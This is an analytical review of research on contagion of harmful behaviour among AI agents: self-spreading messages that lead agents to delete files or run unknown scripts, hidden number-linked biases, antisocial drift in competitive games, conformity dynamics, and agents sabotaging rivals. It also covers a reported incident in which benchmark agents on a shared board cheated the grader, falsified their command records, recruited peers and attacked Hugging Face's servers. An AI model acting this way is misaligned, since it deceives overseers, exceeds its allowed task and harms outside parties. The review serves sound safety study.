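The agents in those runs had to decide for themselves what AI supremacy called for. In a later experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues spread messages that asked for a particular action, such as deleting files from a user's home directory or running an installation script from an unknown source. These messages spread well, even among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. Each presented its action as helpful, with the file deletion, for instance, described as tidying up after a previous user. A message that asked agents to leak secrets failed completely with Claude Haiku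 4.5 and had some success with Gemini 3 Flash. A model may therefore reject a harmful ideology and still do serious damage if another agent gives it an innocent-sounding reason to.

### The second hop

In the runs described so far, the planted agent could message all five teammates. In another arrangement, it could message only one, and that teammate could message the other four. Adoption was much lower because the idea seldom spread beyond the first agent to adopt it.

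The drop shows how testing in a small team can exaggerate contagion. A planted agent may convert four teammates that then convert nobody else, and in a company of a thousand the same agent would convert only the few it could talk to. Papadopoulos and colleagues had optimised the messages in teams where the planted agent could persuade everyone itself, so the optimisation did not favour messages that converts would pass on.

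### A chain of agents whose context is wiped

To study longer chains, the researchers paired an agent carrying the message with one that had never seen it. Each agent had its own isolated computer and ten turns in which to talk, use its tools or ignore its partner. The software then erased the contexts of the carrier and the new convert, and each convert went on to meet fresh agents.

A message could survive this only in the agent's memory file, which the agent had to open to read, or in the file that supplied its standing instructions. Agents could edit both files. The standing instructions started with the default text of OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents.

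The researchers ran a fixed number of conversations at each hop, because the number would have become unmanageable if every infected agent had met several new ones. They divided the conversations evenly among the carriers, the agents infected at the previous hop. With ten conversations and two carriers, each carrier met five new agents. The share of conversations that ended in infection estimates p, the chance that a carrier infects an agent it meets.

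If p is the adoption rate, R0 exceeds 1 only when each carrier meets more than 1/p new agents, which is more than two at p = 0.5 and more than ten at p = 0.1. The rule holds only if p stays constant from hop to hop, which is why the researchers ran long chains.

For messages that asked for an action, p dropped a little at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant. The table shows how the conversations turned out for each place the carrier had stored the message.

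| Carrier | Converted its partner | Failed to pass the message on | Partner did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted agent | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Message in standing instructions | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Message only in other files | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Eighty-eight percent of converts had put the message in their standing instructions, and the rest had stored it elsewhere. Weighting the two groups by their share of converts gives an average chance of converting a new agent, p, of about 0.5. A convert that stored the message elsewhere would need to meet about six new agents to produce one new convert on average, compared with about two for a convert that put it in its standing instructions.

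Converts that saved the message only in a file failed to spread it mostly because they restarted with no memory of it and either overlooked the file or ignored its contents. When they did pass the message on, they were not much less persuasive, succeeding a little over half the time, compared with about 70 percent for converts with the message in their standing instructions. An operator who stopped agents from editing their own standing instructions would therefore prevent much of the onward transmission, even if the agents remained just as easy to persuade.

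A p of 0.5 is probably high for ordinary use. The researchers had picked these messages because they survived several hops, and the agents started out already connected to a partner, usually with nothing else to do. Infection fell when agents had programming tasks, mainly because carriers focused on their project files and failed to pass the message on. It also fell when the software described the partner as a contact from an agent network, which made agents more suspicious. A short warning about ideas that spread themselves stopped infection almost entirely.

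The researchers also built a small imitation of a social network for agents, where a message had to spread through public posts. They spent a long time trying to optimise the message but found none that spread beyond the first convert by persuasion alone. Other posts distracted the agents, and converts rewrote the message so loosely in their own posts that it no longer persuaded anyone.

### When the message changes but keeps spreading

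In the chains that carried ideologies, the researchers asked converted agents questions designed to draw out the ideology and graded the answers from 0 to 2. In many chains of up to ten hops, these scores fell but the infection rate did not. One message about AI rights became an invitation to treat the next agent as real and no longer mentioned rights. Another began with American dominance and ended as a remark that the agents depended on their operating system and processors.

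Papadopoulos and colleagues give two reasons for the drift. Agents often added the message to their default instructions instead of replacing them, so it blended with advice about being helpful. They also retold it in their own words, usually in a form that the next agent would find easier to accept. Banerjee and Moghaddas offer a possible explanation for this rewording. In their experiments, the plausibility of a claim, the reliability of its source and the agent's persona all seemed to affect the model along a single dimension, how well the claim fitted what the model already believed. Each retelling may bring a message closer to what the model believes, and a harmful idea has to change more to fit.

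Drift can therefore make a message harmless while it is still spreading, and the infection rate alone would not show this. Similarly, Agent Smith's picture kept passing between agents that had mostly stopped producing the harmful text.

But drift is not a reliable protection. Some of the optimised messages included an instruction to copy them word for word, and these mostly kept their content. In chains of 20 hops, a few altered versions infected more agents than the original when the two were compared directly. Some of the surviving changes made the message look more trustworthy, for example by adding the name of an agent that vouched for it or a list of those that had passed it on. Hu and colleagues similarly found that comments defending a cheat became more persuasive along a chain.

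### Why a model's resistance doesn't carry over

GPT-5.4 resisted AI supremacy in the programming team, but in the chains it was about as easy to infect with action messages as Claude Haiku 4.5 was. A developer who had run only the programming-team test would have called it immune. Gemini 3.1 Pro strongly resisted the action messages with the default instructions but became more susceptible when the researchers left its instructions blank.

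Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the messages throughout. When the researchers placed a message in its standing instructions, it deleted the message and warned its partner. It refused even messages containing harmless requests, because it treated the instruction to spread them as a sign of harm. This reaction protects against any message that includes an open request to pass it on, but less against messages that spread without one, which the optimisation process was unlikely to produce.

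### A bias that no message mentions

In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied influence that doesn't depend on an agent accepting an argument. Language models link some words and numbers in ways unrelated to their meaning. Telling Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to love the number 613 makes it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The researchers found such links by trying all 1,000 three-digit numbers.

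They then arranged six agents running this model in a line. They told the first to love a particular number and asked it to spread that love. It wrote to the second, which wrote to the third, and so on. Then they asked each agent for its favourite animal 200 times, with the messages it had sent or received in its context, and repeated the procedure over 20 conversations. They discarded the runs, under 1 percent, in which any message named the animal.

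As a control, they ran the same conversations with randomly chosen numbers. This was important because talking about any number could change an agent's favourite animal. The table shows how many times more often agents named the target animal after a conversation about a linked number than after one about a random number. Each figure averages ten linked numbers per animal.

| Steps from the first agent | Median of ten animals | Lowest and highest animal |
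|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.7 to 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 to 5.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 to 3.3 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.0 to 2.1 |

The bias reached agents that had never spoken to the first one. For the last agent in the line, the difference from random numbers was statistically significant for three of the ten animals. Weckbecker and colleagues also report larger ratios, up to about 7 at the last agent, but these compare the best of ten linked numbers with the average of ten random ones, and the best of ten will usually exceed an average even if none of the numbers has any effect.

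A ratio can also make a tiny effect look large. With the strongest lion number, the first agent named lions 1,386 times as often as the model does without any conversation. Since no rate can exceed 100 percent, the model must normally name lions in fewer than 1 in 1,386 answers. Five steps along, the rate with the same number was 9.4 times the normal rate, which is still less than 1 percent of answers.

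The researchers then tested whether such links could make agents less truthful. They used three agents and 684 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. They compared ten numbers that raised the first agent's accuracy with ten that lowered it. After the conversation, the average gap in accuracy between the two sets was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent, 0.6 for the second and 0.4 for the third. For the third agent, that is about three questions.

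These gaps are statistically significant, but the researchers call the effects modest. Talking about a number at all lowered accuracy much more than the choice of number did. The model got 78.7 percent of the questions right with neutral instructions and no conversation, while the third agent got about 74 percent right whichever kind of number was discussed. With an explicit instruction to behave badly, the model got 63.4 percent right.

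I doubt an effect of this size would matter for most uses, though it might in nearly tied decisions. At the third agent, the choice of number shifted the average log-probability gap between right and wrong answers by about 0.26. The same shift would move a 50–50 choice between two options to about 56–44. On the test questions, the average gap was about 9, or odds of roughly 8,000 to 1, so a shift of 0.26 seldom changed an answer.

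The method has other limits as an attack. The links between numbers and animals are specific to a model, so in a group of different models, an agent could pass on the love of a number without linking that number to the animal. The messages also have to keep mentioning the number, so anyone reading them would see agents praising 613 for no apparent reason. However, a filter for harmful content would find none, which is the main reason to study the effect in larger models and with stronger links.

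### How competition changes agents' answers

An agent's attitudes may shift because of how others treat it, as well as through persuasion or hidden cues in messages. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, tested this with games in which three players gain as a group by cooperating, but temptation or fear can lead them not to. In their prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The researchers also used two related games, chicken and stag hunt. Some versions of the prisoner's dilemma included a rule that the player in last place would be shut down.

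Each game lasted five rounds. In each round, every player sent one short message and then chose separately whether to cooperate with each opponent. The researchers tracked a "default" player, whose instructions described it only as a competitive game player. In some games, all three players were default. In others, a default player faced a benevolent player, which valued the well-being of others, and a malicious player, which was instructed to win by any means, including lying.

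Before and after each game, the default player answered yes-or-no questions about 12 traits, about a thousand per trait. Its score for each trait was the share of answers that matched the trait. Four traits were antisocial: believing that the ends justify the means, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and willingness to manipulate people. The table shows the average change in score across these four, in percentage points.

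| Model | Three default players | With a malicious and a benevolent player |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +10.5 | +35.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +13.5 | +22.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.3 | +1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −7.8 | −6.5 |

Two of the four models became markedly more antisocial in their answers, even in games without a malicious player, which suggests that the competition itself was a common cause. The mixed games raised antisocial scores by about 25 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 9 for DeepSeek V3.2. Llama's agreeableness fell by 17 points among default players and by 32 in the mixed games. The other two models hardly changed or became less antisocial, so not all language models drift this way.

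The extra drift in the mixed games is the best estimate here of a malicious player's influence on the others. But the researchers replaced two default players with one malicious and one benevolent player, so the benevolent player may have offset some of that influence. Changing one player at a time would separate their effects.

It is also unclear what the answers measure. The agents answered with the game still in their context and under instructions to compete, so they may have been staying in character. Repeating the default player's instructions during the mixed games increased the drift in the two models that had drifted, which fits this explanation. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the underlying preferences change or only the surface strategy. Reminding agents of the prosocial traits they had shown before the game greatly reduced the drift. Nobody tested whether an agent with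 a raised score would then harm a new partner, or whether the change would last beyond the session.

The agents' behaviour in the games suggests a further explanation, which is that they were retaliating. In each of two published sample games, an opponent promised to cooperate and then defected in the first round. In the second round, the default agent defected against that opponent but continued to cooperate with the other one. An agent that had simply picked up the habit of defecting would have had no reason to treat the two opponents differently.

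### Sabotage answered with sabotage

Retaliation had more serious consequences in an experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Three agents running the same Claude model each had to translate a program on a shared machine, but into different programming languages. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers based the set-up on behaviour they had seen in real use and ran it 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

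An agent would install its own version of the program, then find that another version had replaced it. Each agent was doing what its user had asked, so the replacement was not necessarily an attack. But agents running every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and turned to sabotage. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and planted malicious code that appeared to belong to another agent.

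The researchers sorted the runs into four outcomes: one agent won by force, usually by locking the others out; all but one gave up; all three agreed to a truce; or the conflict never ended. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never ended.

The researchers counted some runs as truces even though Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 agents had first locked the others out and only later reversed it. Anthropic notes that more capable models can use force more quickly, so the final outcome understates the damage done along the way. For example, an agent might disable a user's account for an hour before the agents reach a truce.

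The truces are nonetheless some of the clearest examples of recovery in these experiments. Agents worked out that their rivals had conflicting instructions and no hostile intent, removed their own malicious code, apologised in shared files and asked for a human to decide. One Claude Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," meaning a program it had disguised. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers conceded. That ended the fighting, but the losers had given up their users' instructions without asking those users.

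This counts as spread between agents under the definitions used so far, because one agent's harmful act led another to act harmfully. But the second agent already knew how to disable an account, so it did not need an example. The attack gave it a motive. Fehr and Gächter suspected something similar when fined players seemed to take revenge on cooperators. In their experiment, however, a player could remove only part of another's earnings, whereas an agent with full control of a machine can shut its rivals out completely.

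How to stop the behaviour depends on whether the agents are imitating past sabotage or following conflicting instructions. Deleting the record of sabotage might prevent imitation, but the instructions would still conflict, and the agents would clash again as soon as one replaced another's program. Giving one agent authority over the machine, or telling all three about the conflict, would address the cause.

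The experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from retaliation, because the conflicting instructions alone could have driven each agent to sabotage. To separate these two causes, researchers could replace one agent with a script that reinstalls its own version of the program but never sabotages anyone, and compare the results with those from a script that does. A fourth agent with no stake in the conflict could help distinguish retaliation from imitation. If it also began to sabotage others, it would have to be copying them.

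### Why the rates don't combine

"Infection" has a different meaning in each of these experiments, and in some of them the researchers did not count infected agents at all.

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Programming team | Advocacy of the idea in the final memory file | Share of agents |
| Chain with wiped context | Message saved in files with instructions to spread it | Share of conversations |
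| Unmentioned bias | Favourite animal, or accuracy on factual questions | Change in answers |
| Social dilemma games | Agreement with antisocial statements | Change in score |
| Conflicting tasks | How the conflict ended | Share of runs |

Some of these units can't be converted into others. For example, a 35-point rise in Llama's antisocial score could mean that every agent changed its answer to about a third of the statements, or that about a third of the agents changed nearly all their answers while the rest stayed the same. The adoption rate would be either 0 or 100 percent in the first case, depending on how many changed answers count as adoption, and about a third in the second.

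Even within the work of Papadopoulos and colleagues, an agent could count as infected by one test and not by another. In the ten-hop chains, an agent counted as infected if it saved a message and passed it on, even if the message was garbled and the ideology was lost. In a later comparison, the researchers required an average score of at least 1 on the questions about the ideology, which the same agent could have failed to reach. In the programming team, an agent could count as infected without ever trying to convert anyone.

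The experiments also differ in how they selected what to test. The mind virus messages had survived a selection process, and the linked numbers were the strongest of a thousand, so their effects are close to the largest each method can produce. The games used ordinary instructions, and the conflicting tasks came from a situation seen in practice, so no comparable selection inflated those results. An average across all the experiments would mostly reflect how hard each team had searched for an effect.

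Of these figures, only the success rate from the chains can go directly into the formula for R0. That rate comes from agents that were mostly idle, could rewrite their own standing instructions and met one partner at a time, with messages chosen for their ability to spread. I expect the rate to be well below one half for agents that have work to do and cannot edit their instructions.

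## Simulated populations that drift through conformity

Most of the conversation experiments began with an agent that had instructions to influence others. A population can also reach a harmful state without such an agent, if each member tends to do what most of the others do. Suppose a faulty test leads 70 of 100 agents to cheat, and someone then repairs the test. The agents no longer need to cheat, but each sees that most of the others do. If they follow that majority closely enough, they will keep cheating.

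Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found in *Conformity in Large Language Models* that every model they tested followed the majority to some degree, whether or not its own first answer was correct. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* when this tendency can hold a whole population in a position it would not otherwise take.

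### How one agent responds to a majority

In the simulations, 50 agents run the same model, and each holds one of two opinions. At each step, the software picks an agent at random, shows it a list of the other agents and their opinions, and asks which opinion it supports. The agent does not see its own previous opinion and has no memory of earlier steps. The instructions do not reward agreement.

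The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political, such as globalism and nationalism, but a few were as harmless as pizza and pasta. For each model and pair, they measured how often an agent chose an opinion when the list showed a given split. Let m be the share of agents holding the opinion that the model favours minus the share holding the other one, so that m is 1 when everyone holds the favoured opinion and −1 when nobody does. The probability that an agent chooses the favoured opinion then follows

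P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The majority force, β, sets how sharply agents respond to the split, and at β = 0 they choose at random. The bias, h, is the size of the opposing majority that would leave an agent undecided. If h is 0.1, for example, an agent is undecided when 55 percent of the others oppose the favoured opinion and 45 percent support it. Almost all combinations of model and opinion pair fitted this curve well.

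Physicists use the same formula in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet. In this model, each atom tends to point the same way as the average of the others, while an outside field pulls it in one direction. If the atoms align strongly and the field is weak, the magnet can stay pointed against the field for a very long time. De Marzo and colleagues show that agents can get stuck in the same way.

### Where the tipping point lies

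The table applies the formula to invented values. The majority force is 2 in both columns, and h is 0.1 for the mild bias and 0.4 for the strong one.

| Others holding the disfavoured opinion | Chance of choosing it, mild bias | Chance of choosing it, strong bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | under 1% |
| 20% | 6% | 2% |
| 40% | 23% | 8% |
| 50% | 40% | 17% |
| 60% | 60% | 31% |
| 80% | 88% | 69% |
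| 100% | 97% | 92% |

The disfavoured opinion spreads when agents choose it at a rate higher than its current share of the population. With the mild bias, this happens when its share is above 60 percent. A population that starts at 50 percent returns to the favoured opinion, while one that starts at 80 percent rises to about 97 percent and stays there. With the strong bias, agents choose the disfavoured opinion at a rate lower than its share, except when that share is near zero, so the population returns to the favoured opinion from any starting point.

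A population can get stuck only if β is greater than 1, because otherwise agents respond too weakly to sustain a majority. The bias must also be smaller than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At a majority force of 2, this limit is 0.27, which lies between the two biases in the table. More than 60 percent of the opinion pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The figure was about 60 percent for Gemini and 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. To check the boundary, the researchers started populations with 95 percent of agents holding the disfavoured opinion, using 20 pairs per model. The formula correctly separated the populations that stayed there from those that returned.

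A much smaller number of agents can tip a population if they never change their opinion. According to De Marzo and colleagues' equations, 15 such agents would turn 50 ordinary ones against the mild bias in the table, although the 15 make up only 23 percent of the combined group. They first win over a few ordinary agents, which makes their opinion look more common and persuades others to adopt it. In some of the cases the researchers studied, fewer than 10 percent were enough.

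### A population of fifty that stays tipped

When populations of Gemma 3 27B agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", those that started evenly split always settled on self-identification. De Marzo and colleagues then started more than half of the 50 agents on biological sex classification, the opinion the model is biased against, and ran each starting split 25 times. When 35 to 40 agents started with that opinion, some runs settled on each side. When 45 did, virtually every run ended with nearly all agents holding it.

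The researchers also added 35 agents that always supported the disfavoured opinion to a population that held the favoured one. The population switched and did not switch back when they removed the added agents. In a separate experiment, at most 30 such agents were enough to make the same population switch.

The result did not hold for another topic or another model. When the topic was renewable energy versus fossil fuels, Gemma populations returned to favouring renewable energy even after the researchers added and then removed 225 unyielding agents. Llama 3.1 8B always returned to its favoured opinion on the gender pair.

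The 35 added agents are a deliberate attack, but the head start shows that a population can stay in a disfavoured state without any agent working to keep it there. Something still has to create the initial majority. If each agent chose by tossing a coin, 35 or more out of 50 would choose the disfavoured state only 0.3 percent of the time, while seven or more out of ten would do so 17 percent of the time. A small group can therefore reach such a majority by chance, but a large one would usually need a common cause, such as the faulty test.

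### What changes with group size

A population can also drift to one side from a neutral start. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. In each round, two randomly drawn agents each choose one of two words without seeing the other's choice. In the version they describe, both agents gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they do not. Each agent remembers only its last five rounds and does not know that it belongs to a population.

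Running large populations this way would be expensive, but there are only 1,365 possible memories, so the researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word after each memory. They then simulated agents that chose words using these stored probabilities. The results closely matched those from live models.

With 24 agents, interaction changed the models' individual preferences in three ways. Sometimes it amplified a preference the agents already had, sometimes it led a population to reliably choose one word although its members had no initial preference, and sometimes it led a population to settle on the word its members had initially disfavoured. The direction depended on the model. All four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

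Agents that are neutral in their first choice can still form a biased group, because their later choices may not be neutral. A model might pick evenly between words when its memory is empty but slightly favour one after a failed match. This small preference can affect choices again in every round, and each agent that switches makes the next one more likely to follow.

Larger groups made the outcome more certain for every model and word pair. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" had no initial preference, but their groups settled on "African" 60 percent of the time with three agents, 72 percent with ten, 98 percent with 100 and always with 1,000. The word that gets ahead by luck tends to win in small groups, but luck averages out as groups grow, so the slight difference in how agents respond decides the result. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents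 to about 10,000.

Tests on small groups can miss this. A tester who ran 20 groups of three GPT-4o agents would expect about 12 to choose "African", but 20 tosses of a fair coin give at least 12 heads about a quarter of the time, so that result would be weak evidence of a bias. Small groups can also show the opposite preference from larger ones. Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", and their populations reversed that preference only when they had at least six members.

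Flint and colleagues' agents began with empty memories rather than with a majority already in place. This may explain why their results seem to conflict with those of De Marzo and colleagues, whose populations of 50 could end up on either side. For many word pairs, Flint and colleagues' equations show that agreement on either word is stable, so a large population would keep whichever word it started with.

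It is less clear how group size affects conformity. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found that the majority force weakened as groups grew, so that groups above a critical size could not coordinate. In the May 2026 study, the force held steady or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents in the three models tested, while the models' bias tended to weaken. Differences between models may explain some of the disagreement. The psychology news site PsyPost reports that in the De Marzo experiments, groups running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus always reached consensus and groups running GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. If newer models follow majorities more closely, results from older ones will understate the risk.

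Both teams predicted what groups would do from the responses of single agents, which they had shown many possible majorities or histories. Testing one agent with an empty context misses the effect, but a developer could measure how the agent's responses change across those majorities or histories and calculate the group's behaviour from that. Quadir therefore goes too far in writing, in an account of the naming game study for City St George's, University of London, that no amount of single-agent evaluation would reveal outcomes like these.

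### Adding agents with safety instructions

If agents follow one another, instructing some of them to behave safely might improve the whole group. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) tested this in 1,584 simulations across 16 languages. Ten agents played residents of a closed facility, where scripted events escalated over 15 turns from social friction to sexual coercion and exclusion. Some agents received an instruction to refuse harmful demands, protect vulnerable people and keep to their ethics under pressure. The others could not tell which agents had it.

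Fukui scored each group on an index of "collective pathology". A program measured the shares of utterances that contained private thoughts, sexual terms and protective terms. The index standardises the three shares, adds the first two and subtracts the third. In the first study, with 15 runs per condition, giving the instruction to all ten agents instead of none improved the index from 1.27 to −1.22 in English groups but worsened it from −0.52 to 1.00 in Japanese groups. Across all 16 languages, the instruction lowered the index in eight and raised it or had no clear effect in the rest.

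The index is a poor measure of harm. The instruction tells agents to protect others, so it can lower the score by making their language more protective, even if nobody acts differently. An agent that names a sexual act in order to refuse it can raise the score, because the program counts words regardless of intent. Private thoughts also raise it, although the agent may only be working out how to object.

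In Japanese, when the script demanded silence near the end, 74 percent of agents refused in groups where everyone had the instruction, compared with 52 percent in groups where nobody did. By that measure the instruction helped, even though the index rose. Fukui argues that these refusals were too vague to protect anyone. About 89 percent of protective statements in Japanese appealed to group harmony, compared with 41 percent in English. But the Japanese share was the same with and without the instruction, so it cannot by itself explain why the instruction would make matters worse.

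The description of the method also has gaps. Fukui says the scores were standardised within each combination of condition and language. Taken literally, this would make every condition average zero, so the procedure must have been different. Fukui also says in one passage that the safety instruction was in English for every language, and in another that it was translated. If it was in English, the Japanese agents may have been responding partly to the mixture of languages. The abstract calls all four studies preregistered, but the one that found the Japanese reversal was exploratory.

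The last study repeated the comparison with Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini and a Qwen3 model. The English improvement appeared in all three, but the Japanese reversal depended on the model. The study had 80 runs across three models and two languages, an average of only 13 per combination. The findings are a good reason to test safety instructions in each language and with each model, but they are not evidence that such instructions generally backfire outside English.

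They are also weak evidence of conformity, because every instructed agent read the same text and could have changed its wording in response to that text rather than to other agents.

### From stated opinions to harmful acts

None of these simulations measured whether agents would break a rule they had been told to follow. De Marzo and colleagues call a population misaligned when it settles against its own usual leaning, and Flint and colleagues stress that their measure is not misalignment with human values. Naming an opinion carries no risk and takes no skill. An agent may conform much less when the majority is deleting files, because its training and instructions then discourage the act. In the formula, that resistance would be a large h, which could prevent any majority from swaying the population.

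The instructions also gave the majority unusual weight, because De Marzo and colleagues' agents saw only a list of other agents' opinions, with no arguments, evidence or task. Real agents have other things to go on. The researchers tried five wordings of the introduction and found the same S-shaped curve each time, but the fitted values shifted enough that a population could get stuck under one wording and recover under another. They also shuffled the list at every step, which cancels out any effect of order. A message board that always shows the newest posts first would preserve that effect, and a few active agents could look like a majority there.

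Simulating identical copies of a model probably exaggerates agreement, because there is no stubborn minority of different models. Mixing models might reduce agreement less than expected, because De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models leaned in the same direction across topics. Neither team simulated a mixed population. Both also let every agent encounter every other, whereas agents in real use usually encounter only a few.

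Some evidence does involve actions. In the Check Point experiment, the agent's rule-breaking rose as more of its teammates broke the rule, as a majority effect would predict. Anthropic found that teams of agents trained to be safe chose less ethical but more effective solutions than single agents did. That result may not reflect conformity, though, because teams could also do this by dividing up the work so that no agent saw the whole problem.

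### How conformity differs from single exposures

If a single exposure is enough, one cheat can convert most of the agents that see it. Under conformity, as under Granovetter's thresholds, one cheat has almost no effect. With the mild bias in the table, one dissenter among 49 other agents raises each one's chance of dissenting only from 1.2 to 1.4 percent, which gives an R0 of about 0.1. Yet the same population would shift to dissent if 65 percent of it dissented at once. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one initial dissenter, but less likely to produce such a majority by chance.

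Honest examples should also matter more under conformity. If agents respond to the share of submissions that cheat, one cheat loses most of its influence when 50 honest submissions surround it. The honest submissions make little difference if a single exposure is enough, as long as the agent still reads the cheat. An experimenter could test which explanation holds by showing agents one cheat and varying the number of honest submissions beside it. Vaid's 256-agent networks can't distinguish the two explanations this way, because each agent always saw six submissions.

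The two accounts also imply different remedies. Removing the agents that started the harmful behaviour can, early on, stop it from spreading through single exposures, but it would not restore a population in which conformity sustains the behaviour. Adding honest agents that ignore the majority could restore it. De Marzo and colleagues' equations predict that six such agents would bring 50 agents with the mild bias back to the favoured opinion. That is fewer than the 15 it took to turn them away, because the agents' own bias now helps.

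## Records of running systems

In most of the experiments described so far, somebody planted the first harmful example. Records of running systems can show harmful behaviour that started without a planted example, but they usually have no random exposure or control group.

### The message board of July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face began with a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test, some for several days, and intended each to work alone. According to METR, about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol with some safeguards switched off.

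The agents could install software from a shared internal store, and some that were stuck noticed they could leave text there for one another. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Agents on the board soon turned to cheating, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden string for any task. But they believed that the grading program would also check how they had obtained the string, so they looked for ways to deceive the program or tamper with it. OpenAI's version made no such check, and they could have passed by handing in the string. Most of the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face hoped to learn how the grading program worked, so much of the harm resulted from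 their false belief that it checked their methods.

### Why 700 of 1,200 is not an adoption rate

About 700 of the 1,200 agents (58 percent) joined the attack. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 96 percent that copied an accepted cheat in Vaid's experiment, because Vaid chose which agents saw a cheat, while these agents found the board themselves. As Anderson argues, they were probably already looking for a way to cheat when they found it.

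Figures in OpenAI's technical report on the incident suggest that this selection was strong. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. An agent with a solvable task or less time to reason might have read the same posts and returned to its task.

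The 58 percent figure also misleads by understating participation, because it includes agents whose runs ended before the attack. METR found that of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent took part, though some perhaps only briefly. These agents had been in a group largely devoted to cheating, so their rate shows how readily agents that are already breaking rules together move on to something worse.

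At least 480 of the attackers therefore came from this established group, and at most about 220 arrived later. METR found that agents reaching the board during the attack joined in very quickly. The share of these newcomers that joined would be closer to an adoption rate, although most of them probably also found the board while looking for a way around their tasks.

The attackers were a small share of all the agents that OpenAI launched. If it launched 20,000, about 6 percent reached the board and 3.5 percent joined the attack. These percentages are not good adoption rates either, because most of the agents never saw the board and so had nothing to adopt.

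### What passed from agent to agent

The order of events is better evidence of contagion than the totals. Early on 11 July, about a fifth of the agents on the board were working against Hugging Face. Then one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, another reproduced the method and posted it, and the share rose above 90 percent. The board exposed the other agents to another agent's harmful act, but they learned from the same post both that others were attacking and that the attack now worked. Vaid could vary permission and method separately, whereas here the agents got both at once.

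A clearer example comes from a side project in which agents wanted to falsify the record of the commands they ran, so that the grader would see an honest solution. According to METR, at least three agents managed this on their own, but none seems to have posted ready-made code, and their methods did not spread. On 9 July, another agent posted working, reusable code. By the end of that day, at least 30 agents had falsified part of their records, and eventually at least 96 of about 1,300 agents did so.

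The agents had the same model, kind of task and motive before and after the post, so a common cause is a poor explanation for the sudden rise. The post gave them a method for something many already had a motive to do. However, METR had to reconstruct the times of individual actions and warns that some of the earlier discoveries may be out of order.

METR could sometimes tell copying from independent discovery by checking what an agent had just read. On 9 July, one agent set up a folder as a personal mailbox, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent set up a mailbox, apparently without having seen the first, and other agents began to use it. In the earliest clear case of copying, which came later still, an agent inspected a mailbox seven minutes after it was created and decided in its reasoning to follow the new convention. The mailboxes were harmless, but the same method would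 work for tracing how a cheat spreads.

Some agents also spread the work deliberately. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this newcomer. It also appointed recruiters, who pressured agents near the end of their budgets to join the experiments that put those agents' own tasks at risk. Some of them hesitated before agreeing.

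### Reasons the agents gave

METR had an AI model sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
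| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Most of these agents were pursuing their own tasks, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The table has no category for agents that cite their peers' behaviour as a reason. Such a count would probably be too low anyway, since the agent in Check Point's experiment never cited its teammates, although their behaviour clearly changed its own.

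The 97 agents interested in the grader may have influenced one another less visibly. Some had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which describes a check on how an agent obtained the string. Others could have picked up the idea from the board, where agents repeated it, and the founder passed it to its successor as an established fact. The false belief therefore came partly from a shared source and partly from other agents, and counting the reasons agents gave cannot separate the two.

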